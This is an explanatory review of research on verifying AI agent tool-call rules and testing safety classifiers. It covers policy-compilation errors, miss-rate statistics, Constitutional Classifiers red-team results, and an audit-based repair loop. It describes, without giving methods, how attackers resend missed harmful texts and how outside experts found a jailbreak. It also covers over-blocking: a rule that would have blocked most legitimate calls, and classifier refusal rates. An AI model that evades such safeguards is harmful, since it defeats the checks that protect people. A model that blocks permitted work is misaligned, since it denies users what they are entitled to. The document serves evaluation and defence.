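*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often a language model makes mistakes when it converts a written policy into rules for tool calls. Simple checks against the tools' descriptions, without a solver, found defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two that perform authentication.

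Other mistakes appeared only in tests. One rule in a development version passed the formal checks, but when the researchers tested it on recorded conversations, they found that it would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs.

The compiled rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Yu and colleagues measured violations against a reference version of the policy, so the remaining violations are calls that the compiled rules allowed but the reference prohibits.

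A solver can help find such differences. *MANTRA* (2026) compares two formal versions of the same rules, and if they conflict within a fixed number of steps, the solver Z3 returns a sequence of calls that shows the conflict. Even if the versions agree, both could contain the same mistake.

Another system, VeriGuard, writes a policy as program code and corrects it until a verifier proves that the code meets a formal contract. But Yu and colleagues point out that VeriGuard uses a language model to convert the agent's data into inputs for this code. A proof about the code does not cover errors in that conversion.

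### What a random sample can show

Since harm in text has no formal definition, developers have to estimate how often a learned detector misses it. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n random harmful texts include no misses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is about 5%. If a detector misses none of 3,000 random harmful texts, developers can therefore state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is at most about 0.1%. A single miss would raise this limit to about 0.16%. To show that the rate is at most 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 texts without a miss.

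The calculation requires independent random samples from the harmful texts that the filter will receive. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about three million random messages to find 3,000 harmful ones. Using the filter to select messages for review would save time, but the sample would then leave out the harmful texts that the filter misses. If developers use the sample to repair the filter, they need a new sample to test the repaired filter.

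Testing a detector on a sample of texts supports a claim only about the distribution they came from, even if the detector misses none of them. Suppose a detector misses one harmful text in 2,000. There is a 22% chance that it would catch all of 3,000 random harmful texts, and the developers would then correctly report a miss rate below 0.1%. But someone who finds a missed text can send it repeatedly, with a miss rate of 100%. The theorem behind erase-and-check can extend a measured detection rate to the same prompts with short suffixes added, but no such theorem covers every way of rewriting a text.

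### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its chatbot Claude, on random samples and on inputs chosen by attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates from 5,000 random conversations that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals. If we treat these refusals as independent events, the 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.59 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

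For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues asked people to try to obtain answers to eight dangerous questions about weapons. They counted a serious failure when one method worked for more than five of the questions and the answers were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The table compares the final system with three others that they tested:

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
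|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with a linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and was by far the cheapest. The evidence that it is safer than the first system in the table is weaker than the rates suggest. If both had the same failure rate, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of their 14 combined failures occurred in the final system. This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, although testers learn from earlier ones.

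No tester found a method that made the final system answer all eight questions in this much detail, but one may still exist. The paid testers had also found none for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Repair with audits instead of proofs

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, developed a method to keep a learned classifier consistent with a written policy. Despite its name, the method does not provide a formal proof. It adds small models that use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that its verdict contradicts the policy. If this probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. One small model checks "safe" verdicts for missed harms, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for false alarms.

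A language model labeled the items by applying the written policy, and its labels served as the correct answers. The method increased agreement with these labels for all three classifiers on both datasets. It caught 29% to 81% of the harmful items the classifiers had missed. In the case with the largest improvement, agreement rose from 78.7% to 92.0%, but false alarms also rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

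The method also includes a repair loop, in which an audit takes the place of the verifier:

1. A monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of estimated errors changes.
2. The developers label 300 new items and use them to update the small models.
3. They test the update on 300 other labeled items. It passes if the share of harm caught is at most 5 percentage points lower than before the change in traffic, and false alarms are at most 5 points higher.
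4. If it fails, they label more items and try again, up to four times in total. After that, they retrain the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 changes in traffic by adding kinds of harm that the small models had not seen in training. The loop produced an acceptable update in 79 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. When it could use all the available data, the total rose to 87.

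Passing this test is much weaker evidence than a proof. The measured share of harm caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop. Up to four updates could also be tested on the same 300 items, which gave each repair several chances to pass by luck. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harm in the test than the models they replaced.

The loop also depends on the monitor, because it runs an audit only after an alarm. In a separate test, the monitor detected all ten new kinds of harm in every run, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with unchanged traffic (exact 95% interval 8.8% to 24.7%). When the researchers added several kinds of harm one after another, two caused no alarm, so the loop could not show whether the classifier was missing them.
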